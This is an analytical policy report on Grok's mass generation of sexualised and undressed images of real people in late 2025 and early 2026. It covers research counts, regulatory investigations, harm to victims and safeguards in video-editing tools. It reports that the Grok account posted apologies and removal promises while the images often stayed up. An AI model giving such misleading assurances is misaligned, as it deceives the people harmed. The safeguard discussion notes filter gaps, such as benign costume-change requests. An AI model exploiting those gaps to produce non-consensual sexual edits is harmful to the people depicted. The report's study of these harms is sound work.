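In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research organisation AI Forensics. Requests on X for Grok to undress people grew during December, and a new image-editing feature launched on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

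In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, about 14 times as many. The new feature would have caused some increase anyway, but it was already available for the two days before the post, so the post probably gave it much of its publicity.

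*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies someone else had written the original post. These percentages include people who only asked Grok a question, but at least a quarter of the posts were requests for images. Software classified 83% of the faces in the requesters' profile pictures as male, although only 30% of the pictures contained a face.

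### Altered photographs and video made from them

The Grok account on X mainly produced still pictures. Grok Imagine, a generator on Grok's website and app, also made short videos, which users could start from a photograph of a real person. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a Grok Imagine clip in which Ashley St. Clair dances in a bikini. St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January after explicit deepfakes of her appeared on X.

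An altered photograph shows someone in clothes she was not wearing, while a clip like this also shows her doing something she never did. Unlike the "Chuttamalle" clip, it has no original video for viewers to check it against.

AI Forensics examined two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. It reported some of the material to the French authorities because the people in it might have been minors. The conversations suggest that the counts of images on X, which cover only the public account, missed the most explicit material, but they can't show what share of all Grok Imagine users made sexual content.

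### What the researchers counted

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the Grok account posted from 25 December to 1 January, without selecting for content, and had a Google AI model describe each one. Of all the images, 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Among the 94% that contained a person, the share was 55%. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these proportions, though a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

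The hourly estimate came from an analysis by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. Bloomberg published it, and The Star reprinted it in *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January, Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The other five leading websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour, but the article does not make clear whether that figure is per site or for all five together. Grok's output was about 17 times that of the five sites combined if the figure is per site, or about 85 times if it is the total.

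Conger and colleagues used a much larger sample of 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and the team checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and from this estimated a total of about 3.0 million out of 4.6 million. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case.

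| Count | Dates | Images examined | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | 5 to 6 January | 24 hours of posts | Sexualised images | 85% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

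Three of these results are more consistent than they appear. If 81% of Bouchaud's minimal-attire images showed women, then women in minimal attire appeared in about 43% of the full sample, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found with different software. The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts sexual positions as well as clothing.

Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. If 6,700 images were 85% of an hour's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, whereas 4.4 million in nine days is more than 20,000 an hour. She probably collected only part of the output, in which case 6,700 is too low and the 85% may not be typical.

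Some reports have made the totals sound more certain or more extreme than they are. IBTimes UK describes the CCDH's three million images as "explicit", but the CCDH counted images of anyone in swimwear, so many were only suggestive. The total also includes some images that people wanted, and Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would have met the CCDH's definition. The CCDH could not tell whether the person had consented or whether the original picture was already sexualised, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

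Bouchaud's model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children, or 0.5% of its sample, and estimated a total of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

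*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) restates this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But the CCDH's number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images it counted as sexualised may not meet a legal definition. On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. That did not answer either count, since neither was limited to naked images.

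### The first response

On 3 January, Fatimah (2026) reported an early response from the Grok account in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot may have generated this post, so it is weak evidence of what xAI had decided. When women complained to Grok in the replies, it often produced an apology and a promise to remove the picture, but in many cases the picture stayed up.

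Musk put the responsibility on users, saying on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Carrie Goldberg, an American lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, objected that Grok was generating the pictures, not passively publishing other people's. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused a similar request in a test at the time, so xAI could probably have blocked many of these edits too.

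Musk's threat also depended on X enforcing its own rules. A 23-year-old student who gave her name as Maddie told Bloomberg that two strangers had used Grok to cut her boyfriend out of a photograph and undress her in stages. She and her friends reported the images but never received a response. When she reported a different post by one of the users, X found no violation.

Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, said some users treated her own pictures as permission to sexualise her in ways she had not agreed to. She wrote on X that she did not consent to AI alterations, and found that blocking Grok did not work. She felt unable to leave X because her work depended on it.

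### The limit to paying users

On 8 January (9 January in Europe) X restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell considerably, but AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

The measure makes users easier to trace because subscribers leave payment details. But this deters only people who expect X or the police to act, and Maddie's reports had led to nothing. An edit does the same harm to the person pictured whether or not the person who made it subscribes.

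### The block on revealing clothing

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also promised to block users from generating such images within X in places where they are illegal. But a user can still make a picture where it is legal, and people in the depicted person's country can see it moments later.

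AI Forensics found that on 13 and 14 January fewer than 10% of the account's images showed people in minimal attire, down from around half at the end of December. However, the measurement began before X announced the block. X may have changed the tool earlier, or the limit to subscribers may have changed what people requested.

The new rule left gaps. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's website and app, where users could still generate sexual content in private. By 19 March the company had limited Grok Imagine on the website and app to subscribers, which was open to the same objection as its first measure on X.

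Removal was also slow. Of the 101 sexualised images of children identified by the CCDH, 29 were still publicly accessible on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that images could remain accessible after X had removed the posts containing them.

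Even a perfect block on Grok would not have solved X's problem with AI-generated sexual images. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem extends well beyond Grok, and says that X blocked research into it by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

### Musk's charge of censorship

On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he wanted all options on the table, including a ban on X. Musk replied the next day that the British government "want any excuse for censorship".

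The charge has some merit against a ban, which would cut off millions of people who never used the image tool. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can seek something close to a ban by asking a court to make internet providers block a site, but only in the most serious cases and where this is proportionate. Ofcom says it is "not a censor" in its ordinary work, because it judges whether a platform has taken appropriate steps against illegal content and does not tell it which posts to remove.

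The charge is much weaker against limits on Grok, since someone who can't use it to undress a stranger in a photograph can still write whatever they like about her. A rule covering all real people also blocks a small amount of lawful expression, including Musk's joke about himself and some satire of politicians. X could hardly avoid this without a quick way to check whether the person in a photograph had agreed to the edit.

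### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It was examining whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken appropriate steps to prevent people in the UK from seeing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and removed illegal content quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom welcomed X's January measures but continued its investigation.

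Ofcom's investigation does not cover xAI. On 3 February the regulator determined that the company was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to services that let users interact, provide search or produce pornographic material, so many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside it. This limitation is serious because the most explicit material came from Grok's own website and app. Also on 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened investigations into both X and xAI.

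In February and March Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October. It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a completed age check could see pornography on X. X corrected this, and Ofcom set aside, without making findings, its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content.

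The remaining case is mainly about illegal content. It was still open in early December, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its evidence for X to answer. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

### The European Commission's investigation

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January, it opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce their services' risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case examines whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the network. The second question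 should be easier to settle because it concerns a single document.

The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

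How far the Act applies to Grok depends on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between them and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. In January AI Forensics took the narrower view that the Act did not cover Grok's website and app. If so, the company could keep harmful functions there while regulators concentrated on X, and the Commission would face much the same limitation as Ofcom.

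Vergnolle also warns that a weak outcome would damage the whole Act, because child sexual abuse material is more clearly illegal than almost anything else online. The American government has been pressing Europe to enforce the Act less strictly. A separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect in the week of the article, in which Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of existing ones. Canada's Privacy Commissioner had already found in June that Grok's image generation violated Canadian privacy law.

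### "Subtlefakes"

In August 2026, 404 Media described a less conspicuous kind of fake on X, which it called a "subtlefake". Some are real photographs altered with AI, for example to make an actor's red-carpet dress more revealing or her figure fuller. These are the still-image equivalent of suggestive video edits. Others, such as gym selfies, are entirely AI-generated.

Viewers have little reason to doubt a video edited only to lower a neckline slightly, whereas an explicit video of a famous actor from an unknown account is easy to suspect.

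404 Media chose to show only one example, from the actor Xochitl Gomez, who had posted real and altered pictures of herself side by side on Instagram. In one real photograph she is in a car park, looking over her shoulder and smiling. One altered version makes her appear to bend over, and another puts her hand on her bottom. An altered red-carpet picture shows her turning her back and sticking out her tongue. The 404 Media reporter, who is used to spotting AI images, did not expect to recognise these as fake while scrolling through X.

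A filter that looks for nudity or sexual acts finds neither in a picture like this. A rule strict enough to block it would also block many ordinary fashion and holiday photographs. The pose makes the fake objectionable, but someone who has only the fake can't tell that the pose has changed.

The provider of the editing tool has both the original and the edited picture and could compare them. X normally receives only the fake, unless the user made it with Grok. But even if X had strictly applied its January rule, it might have allowed the altered car-park pictures, because the rule was about revealing clothing and the main change was to Gomez's pose.

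A rule against altering any real person's body or pose without consent would cover such edits, but mainstream image tools are less likely to have one. According to 404 Media, most of them try to prevent nudity, while fewer try to stop users from generating a real person's likeness.

Some subtlefakes carried Grok's watermark, which suggests that X's own tool made them. 404 Media could not say where most of the others came from. It wrote in its headline that such images are "taking over" X, but it based this on a reporter's observations over several months, not on a count like those from January.

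### Payment for views

The accounts that post subtlefakes are almost always verified, and X pays verified accounts if their posts attract enough views. 404 Media found many of these accounts, with millions of views, and concluded that they were most likely posting to earn a share of X's advertising revenue. The payments are small, but one person can run several accounts and post dozens of times a day. At least one account also made money from explicit fakes on other platforms, so its milder pictures on X may have served as advertising for them.

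Money is a plausible motive, although 404 Media gives no earnings for any of these accounts, and some of their owners may also enjoy degrading women. This makes X's decision to limit the Grok account's image tool to paying users look worse, because the accounts that can earn money from the results are subscribers and so kept access.

X could stop paying for posts that contain altered pictures of real people. This would be milder than deleting them, since an honest user penalised by mistake would lose some income but the post would stay online. X would still have to recognise the pictures, which is easiest when they carry Grok's watermark. The measure would do little for Maddie, though, because nothing suggests that the strangers who altered her photograph did it for money.

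## What research finds about harm to the people depicted and to audiences

Researchers have used interviews, surveys and experiments to study what happens to the people depicted, which the January counts of Grok's pictures don't show. This research has mostly used still images and face swaps, so applying the results to an edited film or programme takes some inference. The field is also young. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 articles from psychology and the social sciences, found that very few had explored victims' experience.

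### Who is targeted, and how often

In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Other surveys of adults have found figures from about 1.8% to 14.1% (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, *There is nothing fake about the harm*, 2026).

The figures for young people differ even more. Flynn and colleagues cite two surveys. In one, by the child protection organisation Thorn (2025), 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 reported being victims. In the other, 36.3% of respondents aged 13 to 17 did. The difference in age is too small to explain a sixfold gap, so the surveys probably asked different questions or found respondents in different ways. None of these surveys counts people who never learn that an image of them exists.

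*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 641 women in public life from 119 countries, conducted for UN Women in late 2025. Six per cent said they had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images. The share was nearly 10% among writers and other public communicators, 8% among activists and 5% among journalists. Actors were not a separate group, and the question did not ask whether the images were sexual.

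In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz searched about two dozen websites that host deepfakes for the names of roughly 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. He found dozens of the legislators, and gender was by far the strongest predictor of who appeared. Legislators appeared less often in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes, though the eight countries also differ in many other ways. These results are preliminary. The same method would probably work less well for actors, because someone who posts an edited scene may label it with the character's name rather than the actor's.

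### An outdated statistic

Many publications still report that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those show women. The figures come from a 2023 survey by the technology blog Security Hero. UN News' *When justice fails* gives the year, but Shultz gives the figures in the present tense. A similar figure, 96%, is even older.

These figures may have been right when they came out, but they predate the video models of 2025. People now use AI to make fake courtroom videos, celebrity endorsements and much else that isn't sexual.

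The pornographic share can therefore fall while the number of victims rises. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there were 100,000 deepfake videos, 98,000 of them pornographic. If the pornographic videos tripled to 294,000 while the others grew from 2,000 to 500,000, the pornographic share would drop from 98% to 37%. A percentage from 2023 is thus a poor guide to the present, and a lower one now would not show that harm had fallen.

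No reliable current figure has replaced the 98% finding from 2023, because researchers define deepfakes differently and can't see what people share in private chats. Shultz concludes that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale until platforms and web hosts cooperate. The 98% can still be cited as a 2023 finding. Studies using other methods also suggest that most victims are women, so that claim does not depend on the 98% figure.

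### Effects on the people depicted

Flynn and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of victims' experience, based on interviews with 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen of them, including eleven women, had been victims of sexual deepfakes or of threats to make or share them. The other ten had made, shared or threatened to share such deepfakes.

The victims described anxiety, depression and shame. One woman said she drank very heavily afterwards. Another, whom the researchers call Kim, stopped using social media and became anxious about being in a room with other people. She also received threats of violence, including one to come to her workplace. Some victims were afraid mainly because they did not know whether an image had spread.

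Several of the people depicted worried about their jobs. Someone had put fake sexual images of a woman called Taylor on an OnlyFans page in her name, and one of her managers followed the page. When she told him it was fake, he said he had taken it for "a side hustle". Another woman dreaded the background checks for a new job because she didn't know how to explain such an image to an employer.

Victims also described the strain of having to prove that an image was fake. Flynn and colleagues consider this harm specific to deepfakes, since the victim of a leaked photograph does not have to argue about whose body it shows. One man sent a woman fake images of herself, insisted they were real and told her nobody else would know the difference.

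Interviews like these are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but 15 volunteers can't show how common each kind is. Those who suffered most may also have been the least willing to talk.

There is less evidence about bodily effects. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) summarises an interview in which its researcher Anne Craanen described "embodied harms", including body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Such harm seems especially plausible when a suggestive edit gives an actor a different figure, because she then sees a version of her own body that someone else preferred.

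Posetti and colleagues report larger numbers, but for online violence in general. About 24% of the women had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to it, and 13% had experienced post-traumatic stress disorder. To avoid abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% did so at work. Only 6% of the women reported deepfakes or manipulated images, so these figures mostly reflect other abuse, such as threats and hate speech, and don't measure the effects of deepfakes. UN News says that more than half of American deepfake victims have contemplated suicide, but it cites no study, so the claim is impossible to check.

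Actors probably experience some of these harms differently. They can more easily prove that an edit is fake, because they can point to the original scene. But they can't easily withdraw from view as Kim did, because their work requires them to be seen.

### Sex workers and reused bodies

A pornographic face swap involves both the person whose face appears and the performer whose body is shown. Public discussion has mostly been about the person whose face is used. The performer agreed to make a particular video, often for money, and someone else then uses her body to humiliate another woman.

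AlgorithmWatch's investigation *Click, Strip, Repeat* draws on 25 victims' accounts, including some from sex workers. All the sex workers interviewed said they had lost income since they became afraid to advertise in their usual places. Fake images can also compete with their work, because people can generate sexual pictures of a sex worker without paying her.

Sexualised AI images can also expose a person's identity or work. One sex worker had AI-generated nude images of them sent to their family by a former partner, who also revealed what they did for a living. The images spread, and details in the original photographs gave away the sex worker's address, forcing them to move. A refugee in Turkey, who had hidden their identity in advertisements, received fake nude pictures of themself from a colleague who threatened to report them to the authorities. Someone in that position can't safely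 go to the police, and reporting the images to a platform is also risky because most platforms ask for identification.

Sex workers also get less sympathy. A British woman who found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity said people asked her what she had expected, given what she posted online. The police told her they could do little, because they couldn't know whether an AI-generated photograph was really her. Friends of a Brazilian journalist blamed her in much the same way, although she had posted only ordinary pictures. Sex workers are therefore not the only people blamed, but their work gives others an easy excuse to blame them.

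These accounts come from journalism rather than a survey, and most are about still images. The point about reused bodies also applies less directly to an edited film scene. A performer whose body is used in a face swap may recognise it, perhaps by a tattoo, but an inpainted body draws on many training pictures, so usually no single performer could say it was hers. Performers whose videos a developer used for training without permission still have a complaint, but it is more about unpaid use of their work than about appearing in a particular clip.

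### Violation or deception

Mahr (2026) argues in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that the central harm of sexual deepfakes is creating and circulating a sexual representation without consent, and that deceiving viewers is secondary. Several philosophers had already made this point. Mahr adds that such fakes are a form of "visual coercion", which people, mostly men, use to assert power over how a woman appears.

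Her main example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, the target of a fabricated pornographic video in 2018. According to Mahr, few people believed the video was real, yet it led to a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats. This suggests that deception was not the main harm. Janhvi Kapoor's objection to the "Chuttamalle" clip also supports Mahr, since it did not depend on anyone believing the clip was real.

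Mahr writes mainly about faces placed on pornographic bodies, which viewers often know are fake. Her argument is harder to apply to edits that people are meant to believe. Taylor's manager thought she had chosen to sell sexual pictures, and the microdrama actors feared that viewers would think they had filmed the scenes. Those harms would largely disappear if everyone knew the material was fake, although the violation would remain.

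Mahr can accept this, since she says only that deception is not the primary harm, and she also mentions damage to victims' careers and reputations. Her ranking seems right for explicit edits, because most people would surely still object to a pornographic video of themselves even if it were clearly labelled as fake.

For suggestive edits, deception may be the greater harm. An actor whose neckline someone has lowered by a few centimetres might not mind much if every viewer knew about the change, but she may mind a great deal if they think she chose to dress that way for a serious role. Deception is also the greater harm to the police officers in the altered arrest videos.

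Mahr's claim that the goal is often to assert power over the woman by humiliating her is also open to question. Some of the perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed described curiosity and "banter" instead, and one said he had assumed the images would never get back to the woman. Someone who expects the victim never to find out is not trying to intimidate her. Mahr could reasonably reply that treating a woman's body as material for a joke is an exercise of power whatever the maker intends, but her claim would then be about what the act means rather than the maker's motive.

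### What viewers come to believe

Viewers often can't tell that a video is fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance and overestimated their ability.

A sexual fake can also change what people think of the person in it. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an experiment in which 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed with images of an invented politician. Those who saw explicit AI-generated images rated the politician as less trustworthy and less competent, and were less willing to vote for them. The effect was larger for male politicians than for female ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

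Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake videos with 2,085 people. Videos suggesting a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing. The same false claims did not cause substantial damage when presented only as text. Contract clauses that protect actors should therefore cover ordinary editing as well as AI.

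A sex scandal suggests that a politician has behaved badly, but a nude scene is a normal part of some actors' work, and many viewers would think no worse of an actor for filming one. Viewers of a faked scene may still wrongly believe that the actor agreed to it, which could affect which roles she is offered or how strangers treat her. These experiments did not measure either effect. An invented politician also has no earlier reputation, so a single image probably affects people's opinions more than it would for a well-known star.

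The damage may not last, as PsyPost reports on an experiment with fake videos of politicians in which the negative feelings had largely faded by the end of a week. The effect may last longer on social media, where people may keep seeing a clip that participants in an experiment could get away from.

### Whether warning labels work

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments to test whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. In the first two, Americans watched an invented local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched an invented vegan influencer apparently confess to eating meat. Some participants first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others saw only a general reminder that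 deepfakes exist.

The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason. In the control version, background noise covered the confession.

| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Second (275 people) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
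| Third (223 people) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

The specific warning helped considerably, but about half of those who saw it still relied on the video. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who said they knew the video was fake. About half of these also used it to reach a guilty verdict. The groups were small. The 47.1% figure, for example, comes from 34 people, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

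The set-up may have exaggerated the effect. The official and his crime were both invented, so some participants may have treated the confession in the fake video as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. A fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the accusation's influence but did not eliminate it. Even a warning plus a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions reduced the effect by only about half. The warning stayed on screen for at least five seconds, so a small label on social media would probably do less.

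Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may keep believing a false accusation because rejecting it leaves part of the story unexplained. For example, if they reject the claim that a politician was driving, they no longer know who was. A sexualised edit doesn't create this problem, because the original scene shows what happened. A label that linked to the original might therefore work better than a warning alone.

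Another reason to expect labels to work better on sexualised edits is that viewers who accept that AI made a sex scene can conclude that the actor didn't film it, whereas a man in a fake confession could still be guilty. Both points are inferences, as none of these experiments used a sexualised edit of a real programme.

Fuller corrections have had mixed results. Dan found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm to the politician's reputation and sometimes eliminated it. In the experiment that PsyPost describes, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. A performer may face the same problem if viewers know that a clip is fake but still think of it when they see her.

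Wrongly labelling a real video as fake can also make people discount it. When Clark and Lewandowsky warned some people that a real video confession was fake, the share who judged the man guilty because of the confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A false label on a genuine intimate scene could likewise make viewers doubt an actor's real work. General warnings also made people more doubtful about the real video, so they seem a poor choice.

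### Attitudes to consent

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, showed digitally generated nude images of women and men to 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants judged how much the victim and the perpetrator were to blame, and how much the victim was harmed. They thought women were harmed more than men. Male participants saw less harm than female participants did, and held perpetrators less responsible. Americans blamed victims more than British and Australian participants did. They also thought a Black woman was harmed less by the creation of an image than a white or East Asian woman.

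These judgements could affect whether a victim gets help from friends, employers or the police, but they do not show how much each victim would suffer. In the politician experiment, for example, men lost more standing, although people in Eaton and colleagues' study expected women to be harmed more.

None of this research shows whether watching sexualised edits makes people care less about consent. In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, Fowler reports that Supreet Mann, who led a survey for the American organisation Common Sense Media, believes deepfakes are changing how teenagers think about intimacy and consent. That may be true, but a single survey can't show a change over time. Teenagers who already thought fake nudes were harmless may be more likely to look at them. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to separate the two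 explanations.

In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people said that deepfake nudes hurt the person depicted. But in Mann's survey, nearly a quarter of the teenagers who had come across sexual AI content thought fake nudes were less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". One of the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed gave almost the same excuse.

### What teenagers see

Mann's team surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 44% had seen sexual content that they believed came from AI. Nearly a quarter of those who had seen it, or about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed, said it showed them or someone they knew. Eight per cent of the teenagers said they had made such content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). The true share who had made it may be higher, as some would not admit it.

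Exposure to fakes affects teenagers who have never appeared in one. Two-thirds worried about becoming a victim, girls more than boys. Many of those who worried had made their accounts private or posted fewer pictures of themselves, and nearly one in ten had deleted an account. Only 20% of the teenagers had talked about AI sexual content with an adult they trusted, and more than a third wanted to but didn't know how to start.

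The survey relied on teenagers to judge which material was AI-generated. They may have mistaken some real material for fake, and they would easily have missed a suggestive edit of a film. The survey also left out children under 13, so it doesn't measure how many of them come across explicit edits of cartoon characters.

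## Safeguards in video tools that the provider runs

Many of the teenagers in Mann's survey tried to protect themselves by posting fewer pictures. The provider of a hosted tool can step in before an altered video exists, because it receives the request to make one.

Suppose someone uploads a clip from a television drama showing an actress in a high-necked dress, adds a photograph of a low-cut dress, and asks the tool to change her costume. The same files could come from the drama's costume designer, who wants to show the director an alternative, or from a stranger who wants to post a suggestive edit.

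Google's Gemini Omni lets users replace characters and objects in their own video by asking, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni*. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that the latest version makes clips of up to 15 seconds and lets users refine an edit over several turns. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 is the leading Chinese tool of this kind. OpenAI closed its video tool, Sora, in April 2026, but Sora 2 is still useful for comparison because OpenAI published the most detailed account of safeguards for such tools.

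### Rules and instructions

Users agree to the provider's rules before any software checks their requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists "sexually explicit" and "harmful" activities among the forbidden uses. Lowering a character's neckline does not make a video sexually explicit, so to forbid the edit Google would have to treat it as harmful, which is a much vaguer test.

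OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) has a clearer rule, which forbids users to edit images or videos of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Nobody has to decide whether a dress is sexual. But the rule also forbids making a passer-by's coat red without asking, and a rule that broad is easy to ignore. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that people who break the company's rules may lose access to its systems.

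The first automatic check is usually on the instruction. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describe filters, with a category for sexual content, on the text, images and videos that people give to Veo, another Google video model. Refusing a request at this stage avoids spending computing time on a video. The check works well when someone plainly asks for nudity, but the request for a new dress contains nothing to refuse. A filter strict enough to stop that request would also stop most other costume changes.

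A harmless instruction can also lead to a harmful result. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a user who asks for a video of a civil conflict and receives extreme gore. Similarly, a model might make an actress's dress far more revealing than the costume designer wanted. Providers therefore need to check the generated video as well as the instruction, even for honest users.

### The uploaded clip

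According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the tool launched without video uploads and with restrictions on pictures of photorealistic people. This avoided most of the difficulty, since neither the stranger nor the costume designer could have uploaded a video to edit.

Google accepts uploaded video in many countries, but not from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, who can edit only videos that the model generated. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, which describes the previous version, also limits uploads to ten seconds and excludes images of "certain recognizable people", whom Google does not identify.

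ByteDance restricted the use of real people's likenesses in Seedance 2.0 a few days after concern arose in February 2026 that the tool could produce someone's voice from a photo of their face. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that the operators of its Chinese app stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as references. ByteDance's editing app CapCut also blocks input images containing real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

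Software can enforce ByteDance's limit just by detecting a face, which is fairly easy, and the limit protects unknown people as well as stars. Enforcing Google's limit requires software that recognises whose face it is, using other pictures of the same person. A recognition check could therefore stop an edit of a famous actress but miss one of a newcomer, or of someone in a programme about drink-driving arrests. Extending the check to everyone would carry the same privacy risks as opening TikTok's likeness detection tool to all users.

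Recognising the footage instead would be less intrusive. Video sites already compare uploads with libraries of films and programmes to find copyright infringement, and the same method could protect every extra in a scene. But it would also block some lawful parody and miss footage that isn't in the libraries, such as a stranger's holiday video.

### Children and people who look young

Providers check for minors more strictly than for other real people. OpenAI scanned all Sora 2 inputs and outputs for child sexual abuse material. It says it applied tighter limits to every video made from an upload in which its classifiers detected a possible minor. By March 2026 it had extra restrictions on pictures of "young-looking persons", according to its *Creating with Sora safely*. Google does not let users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK upload images containing minors.

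A limit based on apparent age is sensible because a provider can rarely check a birth date. It will sometimes restrict an adult who looks 16 and miss a 17-year-old who looks 25. Restricting the adult seems a far less serious mistake, at least for sexual content. Drawn characters may be harder to judge because a program that estimates age from photographs may do badly on cartoon proportions.

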